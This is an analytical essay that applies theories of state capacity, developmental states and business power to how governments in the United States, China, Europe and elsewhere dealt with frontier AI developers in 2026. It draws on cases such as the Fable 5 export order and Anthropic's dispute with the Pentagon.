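Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to carry out decisions throughout the territory. A Roman emperor had the despotic power to have almost anyone killed, but he had little infrastructural power, so his agents might not be able to find the person. Leaders of a modern democracy lack the despotic power to execute their rivals, but they have the infrastructural power to tax wages at source in every town.

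Mann combines the two kinds of power into four types of state, with cases ranging from the scribes of ancient Mesopotamia to the Soviet Union. He wrote long before frontier AI, so the last column here is inferred from his definitions. It describes how each government deals with AI developers, not the government as a whole.

| Type | Despotic power | Infrastructural power | Mann's example | Closest match in 2026 |
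|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal | Low | Low | Medieval European states | British testing by agreement |
| Imperial | High | Low | Rome | The American export order of June |
| Bureaucratic | Low | High | Western democracies | The EU, if it can enforce the AI Act |
| Authoritarian | High | High | The Soviet Union | Chinese registration of public chatbots |

The British institute tests models through access that companies agree to give it, much as a medieval king governed largely through services that lords, clergy and towns agreed to provide.

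### A government that can stop a model but cannot test it

The June order against Fable 5 was despotic in Mann's technical sense, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick issued it without the usual review or any public consultation. The government's infrastructural power seems to have been limited. It could make Anthropic act within hours, but it could not get the result Lutnick had ordered, because neither he nor Anthropic had a way to cut off only foreigners.

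Mann uses armies to explain the difference. An ancient army could punish a distant province for withholding tribute, but could control everyday behaviour only near its troops and supply routes. His modern example is Britain's Falklands expedition, which could defeat Argentina but could not give the islands a political future.

A state can have the power to shut down an AI developer and still be weak at governing AI. A shutdown order can punish a developer and set an outer limit on what it does, but everyday control requires officials who can tell which models are dangerous and when a fix is good enough. If officials can't tell, a developer has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with them than to make its model safe.

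The United States is not quite in that position, because government testers examined Fable 5 before its launch and the National Security Agency has a classified test. The government's weakness is that it depends on developers for access, especially during training.

Critics have found Mann's second concept, infrastructural power, imprecise. The political scientist Hillel Soifer pointed out in 2008 that researchers use the term to mean a state's resources, its reach across territory, or its effects on society. The US government is strong by the first two measures but weak by the third, if the effect that matters is how carefully developers run their internal tests.

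Mann also described capitalist democracies as feeble against dominant groups, and the June order fits that description poorly. A defender of Mann could answer that the order lasted only 18 days and that a court later ruled against the Pentagon's treatment of the same company.

Mann's history of techniques supports a more hopeful prediction. Writing began with officials who kept accounts for temple storehouses, then spread to traders and priests, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Soviet planners later borrowed accounting and surveillance methods from capitalist firms. Mann concludes that virtually no technique belongs permanently to the state or to society. If he is right, governments will eventually learn to test models as well as developers do, and the British institute has begun to learn. But they may learn too slowly to keep up, since literacy took many centuries to spread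 and Anthropic has recently finished a new model about every six weeks.

Most published work on state capacity and AI addresses questions other than whether the state can govern the companies that make AI. Zhenyu Wang's study of the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, for example, examines what AI does for the state. Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025) summarise his findings in *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*: governments invest more in AI where their leaders feel stronger foreign rivalry, and AI can then improve policing, tax collection and welfare. A government can gain administrative capacity this way while losing power over AI companies, for example by running its tax office on a private model that it cannot easily replace.

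### Japan's ministry and Korea's engineers

Mann explains what kinds of power a state can have, but not how officials get private firms to build something new. Chalmers Johnson addressed that question in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japanese industrial policy from 1925 to 1975. He argued that Japan was a "developmental state", in which a small, highly qualified bureaucracy made industrial growth its main goal and guided private firms towards it. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) controlled access to foreign currency and technology, helped arrange cheap loans, and left the firms to compete.

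IBM, for example, needed the ministry's permission to make computers in Japan. Officials refused until IBM agreed, in 1960, to license its patents to Japanese competitors for a royalty of no more than 5%.

Peter Evans compared the computer industries of South Korea, Brazil and India in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995). He argued that to succeed, officials need close ties to industry, so that they know what firms can do when they make plans. They also need enough independence to refuse firms' requests for favours, or they end up serving the firms. Korea came closest to having both.

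Evans's theory explains some of the pattern in AI, though applying it here is again an inference. The British institute has ties to developers but cannot set terms for them. The European Commission can set terms but has mostly had to rely on written answers. South Korea's science ministry has some ties and some power to set terms, because it reviews the national models closely and can withdraw its support, but that power reaches only companies that want its money.

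### Without a leader to copy

This theory can hold even when firms know more than officials. Japanese engineers understood their factories better than the ministry did, and the officials Evans describes used their ties to industry to narrow that gap. The officials' main advantage was that they knew the goal, since they could look at what IBM already sold and ask what Japanese firms needed to match it. Officials supervising the most advanced AI developer have no such example to work from.

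Japan tested this limit with AI in 1982, when MITI began the Fifth Generation project to build computers that would reason by formal logic. The project spent more than $400 million over a decade and trained many researchers. It had little commercial success because ordinary computers improved faster than its specialised machines and AI research later moved towards learning from data. The failure is notable because Johnson had admired MITI, but one case does not prove that officials can never choose well.

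Chinese officials also failed at first to foresee the importance of generative models, now the most important AI technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they understood AI mainly through uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. Cheng and Lim write that the science ministry named a group of "AI National Champions", most of them private. The early choices included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, but could not have included DeepSeek or Moonshot, which were founded in 2023.

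The developmental model works better for a country that is catching up. In chips, China has a clear target in Nvidia. Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that Chinese suppliers had less than 10% of China's market for AI chips before the American controls of 2022 and nearly 50% three years later. Those controls kept out much of the foreign competition, so the gain in share overstates how much Chinese chips have improved. South Korea is also trying to catch up, aiming for 95% of the best models' performance.

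Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* presents Huang Ping's view that huge state investment in basic research is uneconomic because China is at a disadvantage in inventing from nothing. He wants the government to use its own demand to help firms scale up AI applications, where China is stronger.

Critics doubt that the model worked as well as Johnson thought, even in Japan. Richard Beason and David Weinstein (1996) found that government support for Japanese industries from 1955 to 1990 went disproportionately to slow-growing ones, and they found no evidence that it raised productivity. MITI also tried to keep Honda out of car-making. On Korea, David Kang argued in *Crony Capitalism* (2002) that officials and large firms traded favours throughout the boom, which makes the bureaucracy look less independent than Evans believed.

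Evans expected success to weaken the developmental state, because firms that grow strong with its help eventually stop needing it. American AI developers grew without much of that help. US officials therefore start roughly where Evans thought South Korean officials would end up, having to persuade firms that can manage without them.

### Party-state capitalism

China does not fit the developmental model well. It had no single ministry like MITI guiding its growth, local governments did much of the guiding, and the state kept ownership of many of the largest firms. Two newer theories address how private ownership and political direction fit together there.

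Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *Party-state capitalism in China* that the Communist Party now puts its political survival ahead of economic development. The party still uses state ownership and market intervention, but it increasingly disciplines private capital directly and expects entrepreneurs to follow its line. The three scholars base this on changes since the late 2000s, including the campaign against large technology firms. They trace the shift partly to problems that predate Xi Jinping's rule and think many small businesses remain meaningfully private.

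Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022) argue in *China's Political Economy and International Backlash* that the Chinese Communist Party's closer control of business has produced a security dilemma between China and other countries, in which each side's defensive measures look threatening to the other. Foreign governments restrict Chinese firms when they cannot tell the firms' interests from the state's, and Beijing then has more reason to keep Chinese technology at home.

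### The platform state

Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang and S. Alex Yang of London Business School compare the Chinese state to a platform company. Uber makes money from rides without owning most of the cars, and they argue that Beijing similarly gains from industries it mostly doesn't own. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Zhang sums up the strategy as "grow, govern, and guard". Officials first attract firms with subsidies and early orders, then set rules and standards for those that join. Once the industry is mature, they stop its data, staff, technology and capital from leaking abroad.

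The theory comes from China's solar panel, battery and electric-car industries. Profit is not the main measure of success in this system, Yang and Zhang argue in *Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang explain why China's approach to scaling AI*. Many solar firms are struggling financially, yet China controls more than 80% of the supply chain. Competition is often brutal. More than 400 electric-car makers have left the market since 2018, according to *The Platform State*, a Sinica podcast interview with the two scholars.

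Zhang has applied the theory to AI. She writes in The Wire China that China set up a national AI fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). According to her interview with The Innovator, the fund bought less than 0.3% of DeepSeek in the company's first outside funding round, but was the only investor in that round with voting rights. Its vote is too small to win a contested decision. Zhang thinks the fund wants to understand what DeepSeek is doing and nudge it towards Chinese chips, though she notes that little has been disclosed publicly. Supporters of the party-state account could just as easily see the stake as a way for the party to monitor DeepSeek.

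The two theories lead to different expectations for 2026. The expectations in the first column are inferences, because that theory predates the current AI industry. Zhang and Yang have discussed several of the expectations in the second column.

| | Party-state capitalism | Platform state capitalism |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' main aim | The party's security | A stronger national industry |
| Open-weight models | Tighter control, even at a commercial cost | Wide release, to spread Chinese technology |
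| Founders and researchers | Political discipline | Limits on leaving, to protect know-how |
| When a rule hurts developers | Officials keep it if it protects the party | Officials relax it |

### Which account fits China in 2026

The reversal of the Manus sale fits both theories, so it does not favour either. Measures that weaken Chinese developers are more useful evidence. Beijing's draft export rules promise automatic licences for open-weight releases, as Zhang and Yang would expect. Travel limits on executives' spouses and children are harder to explain on Zhang and Yang's theory, because these limits may drive away talent and do little to protect technology.

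The timing is also a problem for the platform theory. In Zhang's sequence, the state starts guarding an industry after it has matured. In 2026 Beijing tightened its control while Chinese developers were still months behind American ones and depended on foreign compute.

Zhang's *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* argues that the waste that comes with this system has a benefit, because heavy investment pushes down prices and speeds up adoption. The drone maker DJI, for example, cut prices by more than 20%. Huang Yiping, an economist at Peking University, disagrees. According to The East is Read's *Huang Yiping*, he argues that local governments amplify overcapacity, and that the resulting price wars lower quality and weaken the incentive to innovate. The overcapacity argument applies poorly to frontier training, where Chinese developers have too few chips.

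The platform analogy also understates coercion. A shopkeeper who dislikes Alibaba's terms can sell through another website, but the founders of Manus moved to another country and Beijing still reversed the sale of their company.

The theory of party-state capitalism also has gaps. Cheng and Lim find that company boards keep most of their powers, which suggests that discipline is not the norm. Similarly, Lizhi Liu says in China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu* that for years the government chose not to regulate online shopping closely, which she calls "strategic nonregulation", and let private firms take on some of its own functions, which she calls "institutional outsourcing". The theory of foreign backlash explains the American rule on overseas compute fairly well, but it does not explain why Washington also cut off its allies from Fable 5, since they had done nothing like what the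 theory describes.

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, one of the three scholars behind the party-state account, argue in a later paper that the spread of AI through factories and services matters more than who has the best model. Yang and Zhang take a similar view but concede that America may keep its lead if artificial general intelligence is what matters most. Both arguments are hard to test with frontier model results, since a wider Chinese lag at the end of 2026 would not refute either. Chen expects any correction of overinvestment to come mainly from a political signal from top leaders, which suggests that the party decides when platform-style competition has gone too far.

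### The narrow corridor

All of these theories deal more with officials and firms than with citizens. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put citizens at the centre of *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to control the state. The state becomes despotic if it is much stronger than society, and if it is much weaker, people live with violence or under rigid customs that nobody can challenge. Their cases include ancient Athens, medieval Italian cities, the Tiv people of Nigeria, Prussia and China.

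Between these extremes lies the corridor, where competition makes both sides more capable. The reason is that extra effort pays best when the two are evenly matched. Suppose the state's chance of winning a dispute depends on its strength minus society's, which is the "gap" in a simplified formula:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

If the two are equally strong, one more unit of strength raises the state's chance from 50% to 73%. If the state starts four units behind, the same increase raises its chance only from about 2% to 5%. With a gap that large, neither side has much reason to get stronger.

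In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier argue that very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, by giving the state overwhelming powers of surveillance or by letting private groups with AI outgrow the state.

### Companies as a counterweight

In 2026 Anthropic, a private company, was the organisation that most visibly resisted the American executive. It refused the Pentagon's terms, sued, and won in one of two courts. Acemoglu and Robinson expect this kind of resistance from society, but Anthropic was defending limits that its own managers had chosen and no voter had approved. Acemoglu would probably not count the company as part of society, because in *Power and Progress* (2023) he and Simon Johnson treat the leaders of large technology companies as a power that workers and civil society need to check.

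Companies are also an unreliable check on state power because the state can divide them. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's break. Mann considers playing groups off against one another a basic source of state power, and cites Louis Bonaparte, who did this with industrialists, financiers, peasants and workers in nineteenth-century France.

Society is better understood as the courts, state legislatures, employees, journalists and voters who pressed both the government and the developers. They made some progress. California revived its plans for audits and shutdowns, and voters' concerns helped bring new bills to Congress. But outsiders still depend on developers for much of what they know, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed.

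The theory describes a contest between two parties, but AI involves at least three, including the government, the developer and the public, and two of them can reach a bargain that leaves out the third. When the Fable 5 dispute ended, the government gained early access to future models and Anthropic got its products back, but the public did not get a published standard for the next case.

Critics of *The Narrow Corridor* complain that it is easier to place a country inside or outside the corridor in hindsight than to measure its position in advance. China's continued innovation poses a more specific difficulty, because Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that a despotic state can sustain broad innovation, which they think requires freedom to experiment. Sinica presents this as a puzzle for views of this kind, and Zhang and Yang explain it by pointing to fierce competition among private firms. Acemoglu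 and Robinson could reply that Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, but that reply would fail if China took the lead.

Zhang also disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson, who think that resistance makes a state more capable in the long run. She told The Innovator that China's state capacity comes partly from how little pushback officials face, and contrasted this with American cities that have suspended data-centre projects. Her argument is strong for construction, where opposition mostly causes delays, but weaker for judging whether a model is dangerous, because a reviewer can catch a mistake. For example, reviewers from other departments might have asked, before the June order was issued, how Anthropic was supposed to tell its foreign users from its American ones.

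## Theories of business power and national economic models applied to AI

A government can have the power to restrict a company and still choose not to use it. The best-known explanation comes from *Politics and Markets* (1977) by the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that business has a "privileged position" in every market democracy. Scholars now usually call this the structural power of business, the influence firms have even without lobbying because governments depend on their investment and services.

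### Lindblom's argument

Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sets out Lindblom's reasoning, which has three steps:

1. Governments need companies to provide jobs and growth, because a recession can bring a government down.
2. Officials in a market economy cannot order companies to invest or hire. They can only make it attractive, for example with subsidies and new roads.
3. Officials therefore anticipate what companies want. An official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so", Lindblom wrote.

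Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a thinly populated German state. To accommodate a plant that would initially employ 12,000 people, officials had to change zoning plans, find water in Germany's driest region and move a railway station two kilometres. Tesla had little need to make threats because other German states also wanted the factory.

Lindblom argues that governments automatically suffer for policies that businesses dislike, even if no business sets out to punish them. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, asks why a government doesn't double the minimum wage overnight. On this account, many employers would hire fewer people, each for its own reasons, and unemployment would rise.

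Lindblom wrote that companies "get a great deal" and that the economy suffers when they do not get enough, but he did not claim that business always wins. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business lost a series of fights over pollution and consumer safety between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s. He thought companies were weaker when the economy was doing well, because voters then took growth for granted.

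### How much governments need AI developers

Chesterman writes that vast parts of the economy now depend on the success of these companies. That may be slightly exaggerated, but AI investment clearly matters to American growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of the economy. Such a small sector can account for most growth because growth measures the change in output, not its total. If output rises by $100 billion and this spending rises by $92 billion, the spending accounts for 92% of growth. Furman cautioned that the economy would still have grown without the AI boom, since lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries.

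An AI developer offers politicians fewer jobs for their constituents than a carmaker does. A data centre needs many builders but few permanent staff, and some customers buy AI to employ fewer people. Lindblom's argument is therefore weaker for AI when it rests on employment, which voters notice most, than when it rests on investment.

Governments also depend on developers for services. According to the R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, businesses that build on large models complain about the cost of switching models. Government agencies have the same problem, and the Pentagon needed time to remove Claude even though it could turn to OpenAI at once. Officials need the industry more than they need any one company, so structural power protects developers better as a group than individually. This would help explain why the US government was willing to punish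 Anthropic in 2026 but asked the whole industry only for voluntary commitments.

### What developers can withhold and what they need

An AI developer cannot easily carry out a threat to stop investing, because its competitors would overtake it. It can more easily threaten to invest or sell somewhere else. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then dropped the idea within days. Withholding one model from one market, as Meta did in Europe, costs a developer much less than cancelling a factory.

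The state can also withhold what developers need. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, published by Governing Transformative AI, reports that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market in early 2026 and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A government that can restrict those two suppliers can affect nearly every developer. Developers also need electricity, building permits and, in some cases, public contracts. Lindblom's theory allows for this mutual dependence. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he holds that markets exist only under the protection of political authority.

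Bargaining power can also shift once a company has invested in a country. The economist Raymond Vernon noticed in the 1970s that a mining company could choose between countries before it dug a mine, but had to accept higher taxes afterwards because it could not move the mine. The same is partly true of data centres, but their chips go out of date within a few years, so a developer that dislikes its treatment can put the next generation in another country if export rules allow.

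Anticipation, the last step in Lindblom's argument, is the hardest to test because it leaves no record. An official who drops a proposal for fear of losing investment looks the same as one who never liked it. The EU official gave unusually direct evidence by admitting that Brussels might hesitate to use its full powers because Europe depends on American technology. The delay to Trump's executive order in May is weaker evidence because technology leaders reportedly telephoned him, which is ordinary lobbying. Developers have exceptional access for such lobbying. ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) describes executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attending the most recent G7 summit, where leaders treated them like peers.

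Officials may also avoid regulating companies for reasons unrelated to jobs or growth. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that governments avoid constraining companies whose technology makes the country more powerful abroad. It draws on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's work on how states use corporate networks as instruments of foreign policy. Reis's and Lindblom's arguments both predict light regulation at home, but they imply different responses to a model that is both profitable and dangerous to national security. Under Lindblom's argument, officials would hesitate to stop its sale, whereas a government concerned mainly with foreign rivals might act at once, as Washington did over Fable 5.

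### Quiet politics in a noisy year

Business influence may also depend on an issue's political salience, meaning how much the public cares about it. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, studied the rules for corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, so politicians gained little by learning the subject or opposing managers. Legislators deferred to managers, who had the expertise and the lobbyists. Executive pay was different because it angered the public. Culpepper concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", as quoted in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*.

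AI became much more salient in 2026, and developers did lose some ground. California revived its plans for audits and shutdowns, and the November exit poll found that AI and data centres mattered to many voters. The poll asked about the two together, so its results don't distinguish worry about dangerous models from worry about electricity bills. Congress had still not passed a binding safety law by early December, so Culpepper's theory has predicted what politicians propose better than what they enact.

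The public also tends to pay little attention to the details of regulation. A voter may want independent audits without having a view on how much access an auditor needs or what counts as a failed test. How strict the audits are will depend on those details, and developers know the most about them. The R Street Institute warns that lawmakers without expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate, which can produce rules that keep out smaller competitors. A prominent public campaign for regulation can therefore end with lawmakers and firms negotiating the rules with little public attention.

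Culpepper's theory has more trouble explaining companies that draw public attention to their own risks. It implies that a company that does well in quiet politics should avoid doing so, yet in September Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace of development. He may believe what he wrote, and he may also expect regulation anyway and want to influence it early. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* usefully amends the theory by treating salience as something people construct rather than a fixed property of an issue.

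The rise in public concern is also evidence against the strongest version of Lindblom's theory. He suspected that companies influenced public opinion so thoroughly that voters rarely demanded anything that would threaten business. In 2026, many voters turned against the AI industry even though it was rich and well connected. But most of the resulting proposals would leave developers privately owned, which is closer to what he expected.

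### Users as political allies

Some technology companies get political help from their customers. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed*, call this platform power. Companies such as Amazon, Uber and Google have it because huge numbers of people get goods, services or information through them. Politicians defer to these companies for fear of annoying their users. This threat does not require the company to reduce its investment, unlike the one Lindblom describes.

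Uber used this power in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the number of its cars. The company added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they would supposedly face under his plan, and he backed down. Three years later, after further concern about congestion and drivers' pay, the city imposed a cap. Culpepper and Thelen expect this kind of reversal when people start to think of themselves as citizens as well as consumers. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* describes Google likewise using its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news.

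AI developers have many users, but those users may be less loyal. Someone who loses access to one chatbot can switch to another within a minute, so restricting a single developer may not cause much public outcry. When Fable 5 went offline, the legal challenge came from a business customer that had built its work around the model. A rule that made every chatbot worse would probably meet more resistance.

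Timing also matters, because users won't miss a model that was never released. A government can avoid angering them by checking models before release, while developers who want their support have a reason to release early. Public concern about AI in 2026 probably weakened platform power somewhat, since a person can use Claude at work and still vote for a candidate who promises to regulate Anthropic. But users still depend on these models, and that will matter if a government tries to withdraw a popular one.

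### Liberal and coordinated economies

Lindblom's and Culpepper's theories apply to market democracies in general, but these countries differ in how their companies raise money and train workers. In *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), Peter Hall and David Soskice divided the rich democracies into two main types. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States or Britain, companies rely on competition and formal contracts. They raise money from investors who can sell at any time, and they hire and fire easily. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany or Japan, companies depend more on long-term relationships with banks, suppliers, unions and one another. The rules on corporate control that Culpepper studied are part of this difference, because some countries let investors buy and sell companies freely while others protect agreements between managers and workers.

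Hall and Soskice predicted that these institutions would favour different kinds of innovation. A liberal economy should do better at radical innovation, because investors can move money quickly into a new field and start-ups can hire specialists from rivals. A coordinated economy should be better at incremental innovation, because workers who expect to stay for decades learn to improve a product step by step. The patents Hall and Soskice examined fitted this prediction, with Germany specialising in fields such as machine tools and transport, and the United States in fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors.

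Mark Zachary Taylor (2004) tested the prediction with more countries and with the number of later patents that cited each invention, a common sign of its importance. He found that the result depended heavily on the United States. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose six liberal economies have scores for radical innovation, with the United States at 10 and the others at 4, while every coordinated economy scores 4.5:

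- **With the United States:** (10 + 5 × 4) ÷ 6 = 5, so the liberal economies look more radical.
- **Without it:** the liberal average falls to 4, below the coordinated economies.

Dirk Akkermans, Carolina Castaldi and Bart Los later compared individual industries. They rejected the prediction as a general rule but found that it held in a substantial number of them.

The same problem with the United States arises in AI. As Hall and Soskice would expect, the leading developers are American, and none are German or Japanese. But Canada, Australia and New Zealand are also liberal economies and have no frontier developer, while China, whose developers are the closest behind, fits neither type. The size of the American market and the country's supply of capital may explain its lead better than its type of economy does. It is also hard to say whether frontier AI counts as radical innovation, since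 much of the progress has come from larger training runs and steady improvements to known methods.

### Compute and capital across borders

National models matter less when a developer can get money and computing power from abroad. Abu Dhabi's MGX owns part of OpenAI, an American company owns Google DeepMind, and Chinese developers have trained models in South-East Asia. Reis quotes the political economist Susan Strange, who argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that markets had become "the masters over the governments of states" on many issues. Strange's argument fits AI investment fairly well but chips badly, because the US government decides who may buy the best ones.

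Some national business practices persist in international deals. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in 2025 and became its largest shareholder. An industrial partner that expects to use the technology for years resembles the patient investors of a coordinated economy more than a typical venture-capital fund.

National institutions may influence how AI spreads more than who trains it. In Germany, for example, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has had a legal right since 2021 to bring in an expert when it assesses an AI system. Consultation could delay the system's introduction but could also draw on workers' knowledge of how to use it well. Using that knowledge would fit the incremental innovation at which Hall and Soskice expected Germany to do best, although Germany would still have to rent its best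 models from abroad.

### When states and companies strengthen each other

Many accounts of business power treat it as a contest in which one side gains what the other loses. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that states and AI companies can also make each other stronger. They sort the actions of each side into four categories and illustrate each with a case:

- A company weakens a state. Russian operatives used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 American election.
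- A state weakens a company. The EU adopted binding rules and large fines.
- A company strengthens a state. DeepSeek's models support Chinese public services and surveillance.
- A state strengthens a company. The second Trump administration removed regulations and backed Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, is hard to place because it fits all four:

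| Action | Category | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic briefed officials, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model | Company strengthens state | The agency came to rely on a private supplier |
| Anthropic decided which companies could use it first | Company weakens state | Some of those companies could then protect American networks better |
| The White House asked Anthropic not to add customers | State weakens company | The request may have protected computing power for government use |
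| The White House was preparing guidance to help agencies adopt the model | State strengthens company | Anthropic would gain a customer that could make further demands |

The categories therefore work better for single actions than for a whole relationship. They also depend on which state is being considered. DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state but weakens the effect of American chip controls. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no numerical measure of power and that effects can reverse over time, for instance when a government comes to depend on a company's surveillance tools. Without such a measure, their scheme cannot show who gained more power in April.

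### A capability the state wants for itself

In Lindblom's theory, officials want companies to invest because they want jobs and growth. With a model like Mythos Preview, they also want the product itself, for spying, defence or attack. If the model refuses a task in the middle of an operation, an officer is without the tool that day, whereas a cancelled factory affects the economy over several years.

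The theory also has to account for officials who want a company to supply less. Lindblom worried about businesses that withhold investment, but in 2026 the US government was at least as worried that Anthropic would give foreigners too much access. A developer may therefore gain influence from what it could release as well as from what it could refuse to sell. This influence is risky for the developer, because the danger of a release also gives officials a reason to take control.

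Anticipation also becomes harder, because officials can see a factory and count its workers but may not know what an unreleased model can do. They cannot bargain over capabilities they don't know about. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared.

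Lindblom also attributed the power to withhold to owners and managers. Reis points out that AI researchers have some of this power because their skills are scarce. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. Reis adds that such resistance seems to have declined since.

### Defence contractors, banks and the telephone monopoly

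Critics could reply that none of this is new. Companies have built America's bombers and missiles for decades, and the government has usually kept control of them. Lindblom himself thought defence contractors showed how governments could limit business power, by guaranteeing companies a profit in return for accepting official control.

McNaugher's essay *Business and Bureaucracy* (1980) tested this idea against American defence contracting since the Second World War. He agreed that the Pentagon could control its contractors, because it employed enough engineers and cost analysts to form a "parallel hierarchy" to the companies' own managers. But many contractors accepted this because they had no other customers, while some smaller suppliers with civilian buyers left the defence market. He expected that controlling ordinary companies this way would be very expensive, and that elected leaders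 would find it hard to direct the officials in charge. By his reasoning, AI developers would be difficult to control through contracts, because most of their customers are outside the Pentagon.

Banks have civilian customers and have still yielded to government pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury pressed nine large banks to accept public capital, including some that did not want it. Britain wanted a similar rescue for its whole banking industry, but HSBC refused to take part. Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. The American banks depended on the American market, whereas HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain. American AI developers resemble the American banks when they deal with Washington, and are closer to HSBC when they deal with London.

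AT&T is probably the closest precedent, because it ran most of the country's telephone service and had skills the military wanted. It managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory from 1949 and helped build air-defence missiles. When the Justice Department tried to separate AT&T from its manufacturing business, the Defense Department supported the company. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep that business but confined the company largely to regulated telephone services and government work, and made it license nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties. The government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984.

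These cases show that a state can control a company it badly needs, so the critics are right that AI does not require a completely new theory. But AT&T's technology changed slowly enough for a settlement to last 28 years, and officials could specify what they wanted a missile to do before they paid for it. AT&T also had a profitable monopoly, which gave it a reason to accept limits elsewhere. AI developers have no such monopoly, so a government seeking a similar bargain would have to offer something else, perhaps secure access to chips and electricity.
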